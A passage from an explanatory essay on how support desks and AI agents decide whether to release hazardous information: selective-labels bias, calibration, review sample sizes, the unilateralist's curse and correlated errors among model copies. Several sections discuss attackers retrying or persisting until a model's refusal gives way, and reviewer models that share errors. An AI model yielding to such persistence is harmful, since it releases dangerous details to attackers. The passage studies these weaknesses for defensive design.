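This can make a bad rule look good. Suppose the desk has always released the details only to people who answer a call to the plant's published number. Calls take time, so a manager proposes asking "Do you run a plant?" instead, and tests the idea on 200,000 past requests, of which 1,000 were hostile. We generously assume that the manufacturer knows what everyone who got the details did with them. The two checks have the same pass rates as before.

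| Cases | Rule | Honest people who get the details | Attackers who get them | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 159,300 with known outcomes | Phone call | 159,200 | 100 | 9.37 |
| The 159,300 with known outcomes | Question | 157,608 | 95 | 9.30 |
| All 200,000 | Phone call | 159,200 | 100 | 7.47 |
| All 200,000 | Question | 197,010 | 950 | 5.15 |

In the records, the question does almost as well as the phone call and lets through five fewer attackers. If used instead of the call, it would let through 850 more. This doesn't show up in the records because they exclude the 90% of attackers the call had already stopped.

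Past records can test a stricter rule better than a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to automate its approvals. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could look up whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment records for loans that officers had refused but the software would have approved.

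D'Amour's article explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that puts limits on how well an untried rule would do. The limits depend on how many cases the old rule refused but the new one would accept. The support desk has 40,257 such cases. The question would be worth 9.4 per request if all of them were honest and −192 if all were hostile, a range far too wide to help the manager.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get an exact answer when both rules are in use and each person is randomly assigned to one. Both groups then contain about the same share of attackers, so if one rule lets more of them through, it must have refused fewer. For the pump flaw, though, about four more attackers would get the details for every 1,000 people moved from the call to the question. The method also assumes that the desk's treatment of one requester doesn't affect another's outcome. An attacker who fails the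 call and then tries the question from a second account breaks that assumption.

Differences between staff can provide some of the same evidence without a trial. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses cases assigned more or less at random to strict and lenient decision makers. The lenient ones approve some cases that the strict ones would refuse, and the outcomes show what would have happened if the strict ones had approved similar cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests going further and assuming that cases experts consistently refuse would have ended badly if approved. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice against some honest people, the data will wrongly count those people's cases as harmful.

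A lender can also approve some doubtful loans to see whether they are repaid, because the most it can lose is the loan. The support desk can't experiment that way with the details of the flaw. It would do better to investigate 200 randomly chosen refusals properly, for example by ringing the plant again the next morning. This provides less evidence about intent than an outcome would, but it doesn't release any details of the flaw.

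A service that reports someone to the police usually can't tell whether their stepping in prevented anything, but if it stays silent, it may later learn of an attack, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge. A holder that learns only from known disasters will therefore tend to refuse too many requests and report too many people.

### Calibration when hostility is rare

A holder's posteriors are *calibrated* if, among the requesters it gives a 2% chance of being hostile, about 2% are. To test this, the desk groups past requests by posterior, investigates them, and compares the predicted share of hostile requesters in each group with the share it finds. Calibration isn't enough by itself, since a desk that assigned every requester the base rate of 0.5% would be calibrated but unable to distinguish hostile requesters from the rest.

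It is hard to find enough hostile cases to test a disclosure rule. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated medical model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% by chance alone. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who had the outcome and 100 who didn't, or 200 of each for a full calibration curve. Riley and colleagues treat these numbers only as a starting point, because the right size also depends on the model and the setting.

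Some questions need far fewer cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many records of AI agents at work a person must read to rule out a high rate of faulty tests. If reviewers catch 80% of faults and find none in about 75 records, the true rate is probably below 5%. The calculation finds the smallest n for which

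(1 − rate × share that reviewers catch)^n ≤ 5%

The same formula gives the second and third rows of this table, and the last two assume a base rate of 0.5%.

| What the desk wants to know | Cases to review |
|---|---|
| Did fewer than 5% of releases go to hostile requesters? | about 75, with none found hostile |
| Fewer than 1%? | about 370, with none found hostile |
| Fewer than 0.1%? | about 3,700, with none found hostile |
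| What share of hostile requesters does the filter catch? | 100 hostile cases, from about 20,000 requests |
| Are the posteriors calibrated across their whole range? | 200 hostile cases, from about 40,000 requests |

The desk can reduce its work by reviewing a larger share of suspicious cases than of others, then correcting for the uneven sampling. Mohl and colleagues did this by sampling flagged and unflagged records separately and weighting each record by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 20,000 requests, including 80 of the 100 hostile ones. The desk reviews all 1,000, plus a sample of 1,000 from the 19,000 that the filter passed. Each hostile case found in that sample counts as 19, because the desk reviewed only one in 19 of those requests.

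That takes 2,000 reviews instead of 20,000, but the estimate depends heavily on one or two cases. If reviewers find one hostile requester in the second group, they will estimate that the filter catches 81% of hostile requesters. If they find two, the estimate drops to 68%. About a third of the time, they will find none and conclude that the filter catches them all. Mohl and colleagues also struggled to reach 100 confirmed faults, and for one type of fault they could say only that their best scanner caught between 42% and 100%.

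Could the desk skip the reviews and correct the filter's total for its known error rates? The standard formula is

hostile share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of hostile caught − false-alarm rate)

Here the filter flags 5% of requests, catches 80% of hostile ones and has a false-alarm rate of 4.62%, so the correction gives the true share of hostile requests, 0.5%. If the desk believed the false-alarm rate was 4.1%, it would get 1.2%, and at 5.1% it would get a negative number. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for pregnant victims, gives the same warning about conditions found in one case per thousand. It applies the correction only to reports that a first search had picked out, about 78% of which were real cases.

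Reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a model's replies to distressed users were acceptable. If 100 of 20,000 requests came from hostile requesters, a reviewer who wrongly labelled 1% of the others hostile would add 199 false cases to the 100 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every case that the first calls hostile.

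OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult, because such conversations are rare in real use. On one set of more than 1,000, an automated grader rated 92% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI says that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. A support desk could similarly compare two rules quickly by having colleagues play attackers. This wouldn't show how often real attackers succeed, because colleagues can only try the attacks they think of.

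### When any one of several holders can release

A rule that works for one holder can fail when several hold the same information. If any one of them can release it, the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If releasing would be a mistake, and each of N holders independently has a chance e of making it, the chance that at least one does is

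1 − (1 − e)^N

If ten holders each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 30 holders, it is 79%.

A harmful release can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, every holder wants the best for everyone and is as likely to underestimate the value of a release as to overestimate it. But any one holder can make the release, so the highest estimate determines the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate. If the true value is −1 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a single holder has a 16% chance of thinking the release worthwhile. With five holders, there is a 58% chance that at least one does.

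Bostrom and colleagues use the hydrogen bomb as one of their historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than helping other countries build the bomb would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine's staff were wrong.

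The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an act. If a report to the police needs ten managers' approval, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, a justified report will fail about 40% of the time.

### One requester who keeps asking

The same arithmetic applies when a requester keeps asking the same holder. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a mistaken release, the chance of at least one is about 40% after ten attempts and about 90% after 45. A rule tested only on single requests can therefore look much safer than it is. TurnGate's protection fell sharply when its attacker could try again.

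However, attempts are rarely independent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (a setting for how much a model's answers vary). The model refused outright 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, it would have changed its decision at least once on about 97% of the prompts, but it did so on only 32%. Repeated attempts would therefore help an attacker on only a minority of prompts. An average refusal rate doesn't show which prompts these are, so a holder should test each request many times to find the unstable ones.

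The agent should keep its first decision and reopen it only for new evidence, as with the random draws for the pump details. The drawback is that an honest operator who explained things badly the first time must provide new evidence, when a clearer explanation might otherwise have been enough.

### Copies of one model

Ten support agents might be ten people or ten copies of one AI model. Copies share most of their errors, which reduces the unilateralist's curse but also makes a second copy's opinion nearly useless.

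Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a typical correlation of 0.906. For N answers with correlation ρ, the number of independent answers that would be equally accurate is

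N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

so thirty copies are worth 30 ÷ 27.3, or about 1.1. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by only 1.7%, when answers without a shared error would have reduced it by 74–79%. Letting the copies debate removed 93% of their disagreement and left the shared error unchanged. A manager who watched the debate would see ten agents come to agree and might reasonably, but wrongly, feel reassured.

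Using different models helps somewhat. The correlation between models was 0.59, so thirty answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five models did 6.6% better on average than teams of one model, but no mixture beat the best single model. These were fairly small models answering estimation questions, so the figures may not carry over to judging intent. Stronger models also seem to share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

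Widely sold models can also increase the number of people who hold a dangerous discovery. In 2026, Scientific American described two research teams that submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, both crediting the core ideas to the same OpenAI model. The teams had heard the question at the same talk, which partly explains the coincidence, but a dangerous discovery could reach several groups at once in the same way.

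### Remedies and what they cost

Suppose ten people hold the same piece of information and must decide whether to release it. If it should stay secret, each has a 5% chance of wanting to release it anyway. If it should come out, each has a 60% chance of recognising this.

| Who decides | Wrongly released | Wrongly kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder | 40% | 0.01% |
| One holder chosen in advance | 5% | 40% |
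| At least six of the ten | under 0.001% | 37% |
| All ten together | practically 0 | 99.4% |

A majority vote does better than a single chosen holder on both measures, but only because the ten holders judge independently. If they were ten identical copies of a model, every row would show 5% and 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several remedies, including voting. The first is for the holders to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This takes time and may not end in agreement. It can also reveal the information they are deciding whether to disclose, since a holder looking for others to consult may have to tell people who didn't know.

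A holder that can't talk to the others can still set a stricter threshold for release. Its choice matters only if everyone else who considered releasing decided against it. To keep the group's chance of a mistaken release at 5%, each of ten independent holders must reduce its own to about 0.5%. In one model where good and bad releases are equally common, a single holder should release if it estimates the release's value to be above 0, one of two holders only above 0.54, and one of four only above 1, where 1 is the typical error of an estimate. To set its threshold this way, a holder has to guess how many others there are. The method also makes copies of one AI model too cautious, because ten copies count as little more than one independent holder.

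The remaining remedy is to defer to a law, an institution or a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until their conference the following February. But an institution can be biased, and it is hard to say who should vote. If only those able to release the information can vote, the vote excludes people who would be harmed and anyone who thought the work too dangerous to begin.

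Anthropic and OpenAI used a mixture of these remedies when they coordinated with each other and the US government over the cryptographic weaknesses. This deals with the curse between the two companies, but it can't bind anyone else who discovers the weaknesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the companies' reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs".

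The most serious drawback of all these remedies is that information may stay secret when it should come out. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, but they argue that successful acts of defiance may be better remembered, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, makes their concession central to its case against the principle.

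The historical record is weak evidence for either side because it has its own selective labels problem, in that nobody can count the useful secrets that never came out. The case for conformity is strongest where a release could do enormous harm and delay would do little, as with a method for breaking encryption still in use, and much weaker where the secret protects the people keeping it. Setting a date on which the holders must decide again also helps, because secrecy then can't continue just because nobody raised the subject.

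### Signs that a rule is failing

A holder can look for some problems long before it has enough outcomes to count.

- *The threshold drifts as a conversation goes on.* The agent refuses at message 5 and agrees at message 40, although the requester has added no evidence. Persistence or friendliness has probably worn it down. A colleague who sees only the evidence, without the conversation, should reach the same decision.
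- *Reasons appear after the decision.* If the explanation would have suited the opposite answer equally well, the agent probably decided on an impression and justified it later. It should write down the posterior, the threshold and the deciding evidence before it drafts a reply.
- *Some honest groups get more refusals than others.* Among requesters whom later checks confirmed as honest, contractors or people writing in a second language may fail far more often. The usual cause is a signal that reflects who people are or how they write, with a likelihood ratio that came from a different set of customers. The desk can see this only if it investigates some of its refusals.
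- *Nobody can say what a requester already has.* The desk has probably recorded questions but not answers, or its records end with each conversation. It will then fail to recognise a completing piece.
- *No refusal is ever reversed.* A perfect rule would produce this pattern, but so would a desk with no way to appeal, which is much more likely.
- *The reviewers always agree.* They may be copies of one model, or each may have read the previous reviewer's verdict first.
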